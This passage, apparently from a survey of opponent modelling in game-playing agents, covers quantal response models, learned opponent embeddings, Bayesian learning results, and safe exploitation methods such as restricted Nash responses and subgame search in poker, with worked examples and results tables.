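His proof of consistency also requires the data to distinguish between all the opponent's possible strategies. A simplified game from Ganzfried and Sun shows how this can fail. The agent always holds a queen, and the opponent, with a king or a jack, bets either $10 or $1 into a $2 pot. Suppose the agent never sees the opponent's card and observes the big bet 60% of the time. The opponent might be betting big with every king and a fifth of its jacks, in which case calling loses $7.33 on average and folding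 loses only $1. Or it might be betting big 60% of the time with either card, in which case calling breaks even. Both strategies produce big bets equally often, so the agent can't tell them apart however much data it collects. In real poker, a call would reveal the card, but an agent that expects to lose more by calling than by folding keeps folding and never sees it.

### Opponents who make mistakes

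An agent that knows the opponent's payoffs can predict its behaviour in situations it has never observed. A perfectly rational opponent would always choose the best action. The quantal response model allows for mistakes, but makes expensive ones rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

Here $u(a)$ is the payoff the opponent expects from action $a$, and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive its choices are to payoffs. At $\lambda = 0$ the opponent chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its play approaches a best response. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed a version of equilibrium based on this formula. In it, every player makes such mistakes and accounts for everyone else's.

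The penalty kicker from the previous section scores 70% of the time by going left and 50% by going right when the goalkeeper dives each way equally often. The kicker goes left 73% of the time if $\lambda = 5$ and 98% of the time if $\lambda = 20$. An agent that observes the 73% can infer that $\lambda = 5$ and predict the same kicker's choices against any other goalkeeper.

The agent needs little data to estimate a single number, but the model is rigid. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, all three moves have the same expected payoff for the opponent. The formula then predicts that the opponent will also play each move equally often, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so it cannot describe a player who simply favours rock. The model also requires an assumption about what the opponent expects the agent to do. Some models therefore add layers of reasoning, in which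 the opponent models the agent, or even the agent's model of the opponent.

### Neural models

A builder can train a neural network to summarise an opponent's play in a short list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of writing down a list of types. The network learns by predicting something about the opponent, such as its next action or its position several moves later. Similar opponents should end up with similar embeddings. A second network chooses the agent's moves, with the embedding as an extra input.

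Haobo Fu and colleagues combined this idea with a fallback in *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (2022). Before play, their agent learned embeddings of opponents and a response to each. During play, it kept a probability distribution over the current opponent's embedding. A bandit algorithm, which chooses between options according to their past results, switched the agent between responding to this estimate and following a fixed cautious strategy. Whether the agent uses its estimate therefore depends partly on results, which helps when the opponent is unlike any in the training set.

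Later work moved toward inference from context, in which the network's weights stay fixed during play and it adapts only because its input includes the record of the interaction so far. In a 2024 method by Yuheng Jing and colleagues, a pre-trained transformer (a network suited to sequences) predicts the opponent's actions, and the agent uses these predictions to simulate the rest of the game before it moves. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this method needs to see everything the opponent does during play, which rules out many games with hidden information. Agents built on language models can similarly adapt by using a written record of past dealings.

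### When modelling pays

Better predictions don't always lead to better play. Nashed and Zilberstein complain that researchers often measure how accurate a model's predictions are without testing whether the agent earns more by using them. Two recent studies did test this.

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) used a game in which two agents race to collect food on an 11×11 grid, each seeing only part of it. A transformer took the opponent's visible movements as input and produced a heatmap of where the opponent was probably heading. To train the transformer, they labelled each move in finished games with the food the opponent eventually reached. The comparison agent had the same design but no heatmap.

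Petran and Edelkamp trained each agent three times per setting against an opponent that headed for the nearest food, then ran 1,000 test games per trained agent. They also tested the agents against a forager that picked food at random and a tracker that could see the whole map and tried to take whatever food was nearest the learner. In the table, a gain is the extra food collected per game compared with the agent without a heatmap, on a map where equal players would get 3.5 each. The last column shows the results with the heatmap blanked out after training.

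| Opponent | Visibility | Gain with heatmap | Gain with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Poor | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Good | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | Poor | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | Good | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Tracker | Poor | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Good | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The heatmap helped against opponents looking for food, but made little difference against the tracker. The agent doesn't know where a forager is heading, but the tracker's target is the agent itself, so the agent has less to learn from predicting the tracker. On a second map with food packed closely together, modelling added at most 0.23 wherever the comparison agent had trained successfully, because losing one piece of food mattered little when another was nearby.

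The gains in the table come from a training method that looks three moves ahead. With a less stable method that looks only one move ahead, the gain against the training opponent in good visibility was 1.50, mainly because the comparison agent had learned badly. More than half of that gain remained with the heatmap blanked, which suggests that the module helped more during training than during play.

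A simpler aid could also provide much of the model's benefit. When both agents received a map of where they had last seen the food and the opponent, the average gain fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in good visibility, but was still 0.60 in poor visibility. With only three training runs per setting, the smaller differences could easily be chance. Blanking an input also disrupts a network that has learned to rely on it, so the last column probably exaggerates how much the heatmap's information helped.

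Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues asked what an opponent model should predict. They trained four networks to predict, respectively, the opponent's actions, what the opponent could see, future states of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learned to weight the four embeddings for the task. They compared the combination with three existing methods and an agent with no model in Kuhn poker, a predator-prey game, a food-gathering game that required some cooperation, and a football scenario with six opponents. Each setting had 5 to 20 training runs.

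The combination matched or beat the other methods almost everywhere, and its lead was largest when the opponents differed most from one another. Each of the four predictions, used alone, did badly in at least one game. An existing method that predicts future states did well in the food-gathering game, where the agent sees everything, but did worse than having no model in one version of the predator-prey game, where it sees only part of the game. All the opponents used fixed strategies, so the study doesn't show how well these models work against opponents that learn.

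### Learners who model each other

The best-known positive result about opponents that learn is in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). In the paper's model, players repeat a game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose a best response to those beliefs. Suppose each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the others are actually using. Then each player's predictions eventually become accurate, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

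A tiny grain is enough because it limits the agent's total prediction error. If the prior gives the true strategy a probability of $w$, the agent's predicted probability for any course of play is at least $w$ times the true one. Its total expected logarithmic loss from imperfect prediction is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the entire game, or 13.8 for a one-in-a-million grain. Since this limit holds however many rounds are played, the expected error per round must shrink towards zero in an endless game.

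The result is weaker than it may seem. *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article, notes that predictions become accurate only for what actually happens, so a player may be wrong forever about how the opponent would react to a move that nobody tries. Repeated games between patient players also tend to have a great many equilibria, some of them bad for the agent.

The condition itself is hard to satisfy. No prediction rule works against every opponent, because an opponent who knew the rule could always choose whichever move it rated less likely. The player must therefore rule some strategies out. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, pointed out that this creates a problem for players who try to keep an open mind. He developed the point in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), which shows that in a large class of games no beliefs have all three of these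 properties:

- Players learn to predict each other whenever both use strategies that the other considers possible.
- The set of strategies they consider possible is varied enough. For example, it might include every strategy that depends on the last five rounds.
- The set includes a best response to the player's own beliefs.

If each player thinks the other remembers only five rounds, each player's best response requires remembering more than five, so both use strategies that the other has ruled out. The same happens in fictitious play, where each player assumes that the other draws every move from one fixed probability distribution, although neither does.

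Nachbar's result limits which beliefs can justify Bayesian learning, but it doesn't show that learning fails. Some versions of fictitious play converge in many games despite violating the third property. Norman (2022) argues that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible, and shows that they can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

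Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a stronger negative result, which doesn't depend on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The argument for players who think only about the current round goes as follows:

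1. If a player's prediction makes one side of the coin even slightly better, a rational player chooses it with certainty.
2. An opponent who predicts well sees this coming and chooses the winning reply with certainty, which makes the first player's prediction wrong.
3. Both predictions can be right only if at least one player randomises, and a rational player randomises only when both sides are worth exactly the same.
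4. After any finite number of rounds, there are only finitely many predictions a player could have reached. The value of a snack could be any number in a range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero.

Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. The result doesn't rule out predicting an opponent with a fixed strategy, and an outside observer may still find that average play approaches equilibrium. The argument also assumes perfect optimisation, so it doesn't apply to players who follow the quantal response formula, because they always randomise.

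Other researchers have tried to build a large set of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the difficulty. Adding one player's best response to the other's list of possibilities changes the other's beliefs, and therefore the other's best response. That new best response must then be added to the first player's list, and the cycle repeats without end.

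Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, resolved the circularity with a set that contains every strategy a computer program could follow, as well as the best responses of Bayesian players who consider every strategy in the set possible. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will produce a given output with probability above some threshold, even if the program consults the oracle itself. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. An opponent that tries to do the opposite of what the agent predicts then acts at random, and the agent can predict this correctly. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bayesian players with beliefs over this set give some probability to their opponents' actual strategies (a grain of truth), even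 when those opponents are as powerful as they are.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play in an unknown environment, because a Bayesian player may never try the actions that would reveal its mistakes. Leike and colleagues show that players come close to equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. No real program can run these methods exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to a wide range of games, using strategies that a program can approximate more and more closely, though it can't compute how close it is. These constructions prove that mutual prediction is logically possible, but they don't provide a practical way to achieve it.

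### How a model goes wrong

A model fitted to too little data can show patterns that aren't there. Twenty throws don't divide evenly by three, so a counting model always shows some bias after twenty rounds, and its best reply exploits that bias even if the opponent chooses each move with equal probability. A typical warning sign is that the best reply keeps changing, or differs between the first and second halves of the data. If the true frequency of rock is 50%, the observed frequency after twenty rounds will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Halving that error takes eighty rounds in total. An agent can check such margins continually with confidence sequences, which the section on exploiting an opponent safely explains.

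More data won't fix a model that leaves out the opponent's true strategy. The agent becomes more certain of one of the strategies the model does include, but that strategy's predictions don't match the opponent's play. In Ganzfried's example, the agent becomes almost sure that it faces type A, which throws rock 20% of the time. Type A would throw about 60 rocks in 300 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 7, but the opponent has thrown 100.

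When an opponent changes strategy, a model that used to predict its moves well starts to predict them badly. Suppose the biased player throws rock half the time for 200 rounds, then switches to throwing scissors half the time. An agent that counts all past moves equally keeps playing paper for about another 100 rounds and loses a net 25 rounds, half of its net gain before the switch. Giving old rounds less weight speeds up the adjustment, but the agent's estimates then rest on less data.

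The agent can't tell a planted pattern from a real one until the opponent abandons it. After the same 200 rounds, a deceptive opponent could switch to throwing only scissors and win about 25 rounds before the agent stopped playing paper. Since the pattern had cost the opponent about 50, the trick loses money if the stakes never change. It breaks even if the stakes double before the switch and makes a profit if they rise further. A change is therefore suspicious if it coincides with higher stakes or comes just after the agent has started to exploit the pattern. However, Ganzfried and Sun point out that an honest player may also change style on noticing what others have come to expect. Because the agent can't detect the trick in advance, it has to protect itself by limiting how much it risks on the model.

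## Choosing a response that limits the loss if the model is wrong

An agent with a model of its opponent can decide how much it is willing to lose if the model is wrong, then exploit the model as far as that limit allows. McCracken and Bowling made this idea precise in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004). They were worried that many methods of the time could do arbitrarily badly against opponents that cannot be modelled.

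### Epsilon-safe best responses

A strategy is epsilon-safe if its exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\hat y$ is the opponent model and $v$ the value of the game, the epsilon-safe best response solves

$$\max_x u(x,\hat y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x,y) \ge v - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } y.$$

In a small game, finding such a response needs only a minor change to the linear program for the security strategy. The value $v$ is now fixed, each constraint lets the payoff fall below $v$ by up to $\varepsilon$, and the program maximises the payoff against the model.

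The earlier rock-paper-scissors player believes that the opponent throws rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If so, always playing paper would gain 0.25 a round, but it has an exploitability of 1. A simple way to reduce the risk is to play paper in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds and the even mix in the rest. This has an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ and would gain $0.25\varepsilon$ a round.

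The player can gain twice as much for the same exploitability by leaving rock at one third and moving probability from scissors to paper. Playing rock 1/3, paper $1/3+\varepsilon$ and scissors $1/3-\varepsilon$ also has an exploitability of $\varepsilon$, but gains $0.5\varepsilon$ against the model. Mixing in pure paper gains less because it also takes probability from rock, which breaks even against the model and protects the player against scissors.

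At $\varepsilon = 1/3$ the probability of scissors reaches zero. Any further increase in paper has to come from rock, and the gain, now $(1+\varepsilon)/8$, rises only a quarter as fast.

| Exploitability allowed | Best reply (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain if the belief is right | Gain from mixing in pure paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
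| 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The player can therefore get two thirds of the maximum gain while taking one third of the maximum risk. Trade-off curves in poker have the same general shape, often with a sharper bend.

### Restricted Nash responses

McCracken and Bowling used their method only in rock-paper-scissors, and computing epsilon-safe best responses directly was infeasible even for moderately sized games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), found a way around this that uses ordinary equilibrium solvers. They imagined facing a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75% of hands exactly like the old version and the rest in some unknown way. A restricted Nash response is the agent's part of an equilibrium in a game that represents this situation:

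1. Before each hand, chance decides whether the opponent is restricted (with probability $p$) or free.
2. A restricted opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. A free opponent can play any strategy.
3. The agent doesn't learn which kind of opponent it has, so it must play the same strategy against both.

The free opponent plays whatever hurts the agent most, so the agent's problem is

$$\max_x \; p\,u(x,\hat y) + (1-p)\min_y u(x,y).$$

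Assuming that the free opponent plays an equilibrium strategy of the original game would not be enough to limit the loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a blend of the biased player and one who plays each move equally often still favours rock, however small the biased player's share. The best response to that blend is always paper, which has the maximum exploitability of 1.

Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is also an epsilon-safe best response for some $\varepsilon$. Let $x$ be a restricted Nash response with $p$ below 1, let $\varepsilon$ be its exploitability, and let $y'$ be the free opponent's strategy. The proof compares $x$ with any rival strategy $x'$ whose exploitability is no higher:

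1. The free opponent does as much damage as possible, so $u(x,y') = v-\varepsilon$. In the modified game, $x$ therefore earns $p\,u(x,\hat y) + (1-p)(v-\varepsilon)$.
2. The rival cannot earn more than this in the modified game, because $x$ is a best response there.
3. The rival earns $p\,u(x',\hat y) + (1-p)\,u(x',y')$. Its exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$, so $u(x',y')$ is at least $v-\varepsilon$.
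4. Combining these facts and cancelling $(1-p)(v-\varepsilon)$ from both sides leaves $u(x,\hat y) \ge u(x',\hat y)$. No strategy that is equally safe earns more against the model.

If $p = 1$, then $x$ is simply a best response to the model, and the result holds with $\varepsilon$ equal to its exploitability.

A similar comparison limits the risk. Let $G$ be the amount by which the agent's payoff against the model exceeds $v$. An equilibrium strategy earns at least $v$ in the modified game, and the restricted response must do at least as well, so $pG \ge (1-p)\varepsilon$. Rearranging gives

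$$\varepsilon \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,G.$$

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) seems to have been the first paper to state this bound explicitly. The agent never risks more than its potential gain when $p = 0.5$, but may risk up to nine times its potential gain when $p = 0.9$.

### How the reply depends on confidence

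In rock-paper-scissors, the restricted response changes in jumps as $p$ rises. On the first part of the trade-off curve, each unit of exploitability adds 0.5 to the gain, so it is worth accepting only if $0.5p$ exceeds $1-p$, which means $p$ above 2/3. On the flatter part, each unit adds 0.125, so $p$ must exceed 8/9.

| Confidence in the model | Restricted Nash response | Gain if right | Worst case |
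|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.250 | −1 |

Suppose the opponent either fits the model or always throws scissors. At 80% confidence in the model, paper only breaks even, while the middle reply earns an average of 0.067 a round. The middle reply stays profitable down to 67% confidence.

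The jumps make it hard to obtain a particular level of safety, such as an exploitability of 0.1. At exactly $p = 2/3$, every reply on the first part of the curve is equally good in the modified game, so a solver might return any of them. One can instead play the rock-and-paper mixture 30% of the time and the even mix otherwise, which gives exactly the best reply for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### The 2007 poker experiment

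Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in heads-up limit hold'em against seven existing programs. They modelled each program from about 5 million hands it played against an opponent that called and raised at random. The model used the observed frequency of each action and assumed a call wherever there were no observations. They then computed a best response to each model and a restricted Nash response, with $p$ set so that the restricted Nash response could be exploited for about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the bet size in the first two rounds, and folding every hand loses 750 millibets a hand.

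Every counter-strategy played against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy called CFR5. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
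| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best responses lost 42 of their 49 pairings with programs in the group of eight that they did not target, and the best response to A60 lost 701 a hand to A80. Every best response aimed at a different program lost to A60, even though A60 is very weak. The restricted responses lost only 12 of their 49 pairings, never by more than 45 a hand.

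Restricted responses were also less sensitive to small differences between programs. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets from S1239, about 30% less than the best response designed for S1239. With restricted responses, using the wrong one of the two models reduced winnings by only 6 millibets, from 111 to 105.

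The averages understate how much robustness reduced winnings against the weakest opponents, though. CFR5 averaged 56 without any model, about the same as most of the restricted responses. The choice between methods depends on how likely the agent is to face its target. Suppose that it otherwise meets one of the other seven opponents at random. When the target is A60, the restricted response beats CFR5 on average if the probability of meeting the target is above about 8%, and the unrestricted best response beats both above about 23%. For PsOpti4, which has smaller weaknesses, the thresholds are about 31% and 80%. These calculations favour the unrestricted best response, because none of the opponents was looking for its weaknesses.

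A fairer test uses opponents that were not used to build the agent. Johanson and colleagues built two agents, one with restricted responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298 and one with unrestricted responses. Each agent used a bandit algorithm to switch among its responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Both played BluffBot and Monash, two independently written programs that had come second and third in an event at the 2006 computer poker competition. The restricted agent won more from these two than a near-equilibrium strategy did, while the unrestricted agent did poorly. Even against the four programs used to build the agents, the unrestricted agent's advantage came entirely from A80.

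The limit of about 100 millibets applied only in a simplified game with 6.45 billion states, in which similar hands were treated as identical. The full game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, and the strategies' exploitability there may have been much higher. Lisý and Bowling later found that this kind of simplification caused most of the weakness in no-limit programs.

### Trusting some parts of a model more than others

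A single $p$ sets the same level of confidence in every part of the model, although some situations come up far more often than others. After a few hundred hands of poker, a model like the one above would consist mostly of assumed calls, and a restricted Nash response would exploit them as heavily as it exploits well-measured frequencies.

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, dealt with this by giving each of the opponent's information sets its own $p$, depending on how much data the agent has there. For example, if $p = 0.9n/(n+10)$ after $n$ observations of a situation, the opponent is completely free in situations the agent has never observed, and follows the model 45% of the time after ten observations and 88% after 500. The agent still finds its strategy by solving a modified game. Johanson and Bowling report good results in limit hold'em even with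 very little data.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested this type of response in Leduc Hold'em, where they could compute gains and exploitability exactly. Given a perfect model of a player who called far too often, a response with $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The trade-off between gain and exploitability was much less favourable against a player already close to equilibrium, and responses with low exploitability gained almost nothing.

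They also compared restricted responses with simple mixing when the agent had to estimate the model during play, using 800-hand matches against 24 opponents. Playing a best response to the estimated model half the time and equilibrium otherwise gained an average of 0.227 chips a hand by the end, but its exploitability reached 2.04. A restricted response with $p = 0.5$ and the same estimation method gained 0.193, which is 15% less, but its exploitability was at most 0.143, which is 93% lower.

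Mixing does so badly because a best response is an extreme strategy even when the model predicts only a mild bias. If a player expects a rock-paper-scissors opponent to throw rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is to always play paper. This gains an average of 0.01 per game if the model is right, but can lose 1 per game if it is wrong. In Li and Huang's perfect-model test, the best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy.

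Neither method came close to the 1.169 chips a hand that a player with a perfect model would have won. Many opponents deviated only slightly in a lot of situations, and 800 hands were too few to confirm such deviations. Li and Huang's full system also computes how exploitable each new strategy is before playing it. The next section explains this safeguard.

### When the opponent has its own interests

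Epsilon-safe and restricted Nash responses treat the opponent's gain as the agent's loss. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, show how they can fail in general-sum games. If the opponent has a move that gives the agent its worst possible payoff whatever the agent does, every strategy has the same worst case and is therefore epsilon-safe. The agent then plays the full best response to its model, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With restricted Nash responses, more confidence in the model can shift the modified game from one equilibrium to another in which the agent does worse even against the model.

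Damer and Gini's alternative distinguishes between a selfish opponent and a hostile one. With probability $w$, the opponent follows the prediction. Otherwise, it sees the agent's strategy and chooses the reply $b(x)$ that is best for itself. In addition, the agent must never risk falling more than $r$ below its security value:

$$\max_x \; w\,u(x,\hat y) + (1-w)\,u(x,b(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x,y) \ge v - r \ \text{ for every } y.$$

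Their main example is a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that adds lizard and Spock. Each move beats two others and loses to two. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1. The moves also form a circle, and both players gain 0.5 if they choose neighbouring moves or lose 0.5 if they choose moves that are further apart. The security value is 0. Suppose the agent predicts rock and $r$ is too large to matter:

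| Weight on the prediction | Strategy | Against rock | Against a selfish opponent | Against a hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Spock 60%, scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Above 0.6 | Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Against the mixture, rock is one of two equally good replies for a selfish opponent, so the agent can earn 0.7 even if it was wrong about the opponent's reasons. That figure assumes the opponent breaks the tie in the agent's favour, but the agent could make rock strictly better for the opponent by playing scissors slightly more often. Against constant Spock, a selfish opponent plays paper and earns 1.5, while a hostile one plays lizard and earns only 0.5, because that hurts the agent more. Setting $r$ below 0.6 would rule out both strategies.

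The difference between selfish and hostile opponents matters even more in the traveller's dilemma. Each player names a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one also receives 1 from the other. Any pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium, because undercutting by one only breaks even, but only when both name 1 does every switch by one player leave that player worse off. This equilibrium gives each player 1, which is also the agent's security value. But if the agent commits to naming 10 and the opponent knows it, a selfish opponent's best choices are 9 and 10, which give the agent 8 and 10 respectively. By naming 10, the agent risks getting at most 1 less than its security value. In Damer and Gini's simulations, the restricted Nash response quickly settled on naming 1, while the methods that planned for a selfish opponent did well.

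Damer and Gini's agent set $w$ and $r$ from experience, and an opponent who changed behaviour could take advantage of this. Fifty rounds of success against a simple learner, which watched before responding, left the agent very confident and willing to take large risks. When the learner began to play best responses, the agent was slow to change either setting. (A later section covers safe equilibrium, which builds a hedge against irrational play into the equilibrium itself.)

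### Searching only the rest of the hand

A restricted Nash response must be computed for the whole game, and recomputed from scratch whenever the model changes. Johanson and colleagues report that theirs took less than a day to compute, but even an hour would be too long for an agent that updates its model after every hand. Strong poker programs face a similar limit on computing time, so they compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, known as a blueprint, and improve it during play by solving only the rest of the current hand.

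Hidden information makes this risky, as Milec, Kubíček and Lisý illustrate with a small game in which the opponent secretly chooses one of two sets of payoffs, A or B. The agent then picks heads or tails, and the opponent guesses which. If the agent picks heads with probability $h$ between 1/3 and 3/4, the opponent can win $2h$ under A and $2-h$ under B. The agent's only equilibrium strategy is $h = 2/3$, which limits the opponent to 4/3 either way.

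In equilibrium, the opponent chooses A one third of the time. Suppose the agent solves only the rest of the game and treats that frequency as fixed. The opponent's average winnings are then $\tfrac13(2h) + \tfrac23(2-h) = \tfrac43$ for any $h$ in the range, so a solver may return $h = 1/3$. This makes the agent exploitable, because an opponent who switches to always choosing B wins 5/3 against $h = 1/3$.

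The usual remedy is to add a few artificial moves, called a gadget, at the start of the part being solved. The gadget lets the opponent reconsider how it got there, for example by choosing which hand to hold, so the agent must protect itself against every possibility.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022), used a gadget to build Safe Exploitation Search. For each hand $I$ that the opponent might hold, let $M(I)$ be the opponent's expected payoff under the blueprint minus the most it could earn against the agent's new strategy. If $\hat p(I)$ is the estimated probability of that hand, the search maximises

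$$\alpha \sum_I \hat p(I)\,M(I) + (1-\alpha)\min_I M(I).$$

The first term rewards the agent for doing well against the hands the opponent probably holds, and the second protects it against the hand that would be worst for it. In the gadget, with probability $\alpha$, chance deals the opponent a hand according to the estimate. Otherwise, the opponent chooses its own hand.

The exploitability of the result is at most

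$$\varepsilon^* + \frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\varepsilon^*$ is the exploitability of an equilibrium strategy that must match the blueprint outside the searched parts of the game. $\Delta$ is the largest error in the blueprint's values for the opponent's hands, and $\tau$ is the largest proportional difference between the estimated and equilibrium probabilities of a hand. With $\alpha = 0$, the second term is $2\Delta$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it is $5\Delta$ if $\tau = 0.5$ and $20\Delta$ if $\tau = 1$, and there is no bound at all once $\tau$ reaches about 1.17. The guarantee is therefore weakest against players with unusual habits, who are often the most profitable to exploit.

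In Flop Hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, Safe Exploitation Search took 10 seconds of computing time a round. Recomputing a restricted Nash response for the whole game took about 190 seconds and won a similar amount, but was much more exploitable. Liu and colleagues also compared their search with a version that relied on the model's predictions for the rest of the hand. With small errors in the model and $\alpha = 1$, that version was 33 times as exploitable as a safety-only search ($\alpha = 0$), while Safe Exploitation Search was less than twice as exploitable. At $\alpha = 0.3$, Safe Exploitation Search won about a fifth more than the safety-only search.

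The search is robust partly because it uses little of the model. It uses the model to estimate which hands the opponent is likely to hold but assumes perfect play from then on, so it can't target a player's habit of folding too often on the last card. In a game without hidden information, the position is already known, so the method cannot exploit the opponent at all. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý found that in Leduc Hold'em it gained only slightly more than the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent.

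### Using more of the model

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý's method solves the restricted game a few moves at a time. The model fixes the restricted opponent's actions within that range, and a table or neural network estimates the value of the positions beyond it. They found that standard gadgets misjudge risk when the agent deliberately weakens its own strategy. In one example the agent stood to lose 3, but one type of gadget put the loss at 3.5 and another at 2. Their solution is to keep the earlier parts of the game in the calculation, which makes each step larger than the last. This is manageable in poker, but not in a game as long as Stratego.

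The bound of $\frac{p}{1-p}G$ still applies, with extra terms for errors in the estimated values. In Leduc Hold'em, the method could gain more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while its exploitability stayed close to zero. At $p = 0.5$ the bound allows exploitability as large as the gain, but exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. However, when the opponent was near-optimal and the value estimates were imprecise, exploitability sometimes exceeded the gain.

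A version with no protection ($p = 1$) that knew Slumbot's exact strategy won 1.77 big blinds a hand from it, compared with 1.39 for the local best response test. This result shows how well search can do with a perfect opponent model in a large game, but not how the robust version would perform there.

The method still assumes perfect play beyond its search range. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates what this misses with a tiny game of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a 2×2 board, and the opponent always fires at the top-left square last. Hiding the ship there wins every time, but a search that looks only one or two moves ahead doesn't find this and wins no more than the value of the game.

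The improved method lets each player choose from a short list of complete strategies at the point where the search stops, except that the restricted opponent follows the model. The agent can then estimate how each of its own strategies would do against the model by simulating the rest of the game. In Leduc Hold'em with $p = 1$, the improved method won 2.3 chips a hand from an opponent who only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second, while the earlier method won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.48 to 2.54.

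The method would give an exact restricted Nash response if the lists contained every strategy worth considering, but that would mean about $10^{25}$ strategies in a medium-sized game of Battleships. In Leduc, the agent's list had two strategies, and the resulting strategy remained exploitable even when $p$ was set for maximum caution.

### Adaptation safety

In large games, the blueprint is itself exploitable. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that comparing an exploiting strategy with a perfect equilibrium is too strict. The agent would otherwise have played its blueprint, so it loses no security if its new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. They call a method adaptation safe if it always meets this condition.

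In one rock-paper-scissors example, a player's blueprint is to play rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. This strategy has an exploitability of 0.25 and loses 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Changing to rock 1/2, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/4 keeps the exploitability at 0.25 but wins 0.25 a round against that opponent.

Their search method, OX-Search, also uses estimates of the opponent's hand, but treats safety as a strict requirement instead of weighing it against profit:

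$$\max \sum_I \hat p(I)\,M(I) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(I) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } I.$$

$M(I)$ compares the most the opponent could earn with hand $I$ against the blueprint with the most it could earn against the new strategy. If no hand becomes more profitable for the opponent, the agent's exploitability cannot rise, however wrong the estimates are. The gadget enforces this condition by often dealing the opponent a random hand and letting it decline to play. The opponent declines unless the new strategy does worse than the blueprint against that hand, so the solver learns to avoid such strategies. With a finite penalty weight $\beta$, exploitability can rise by at most the game's payoff range divided by $\beta$.

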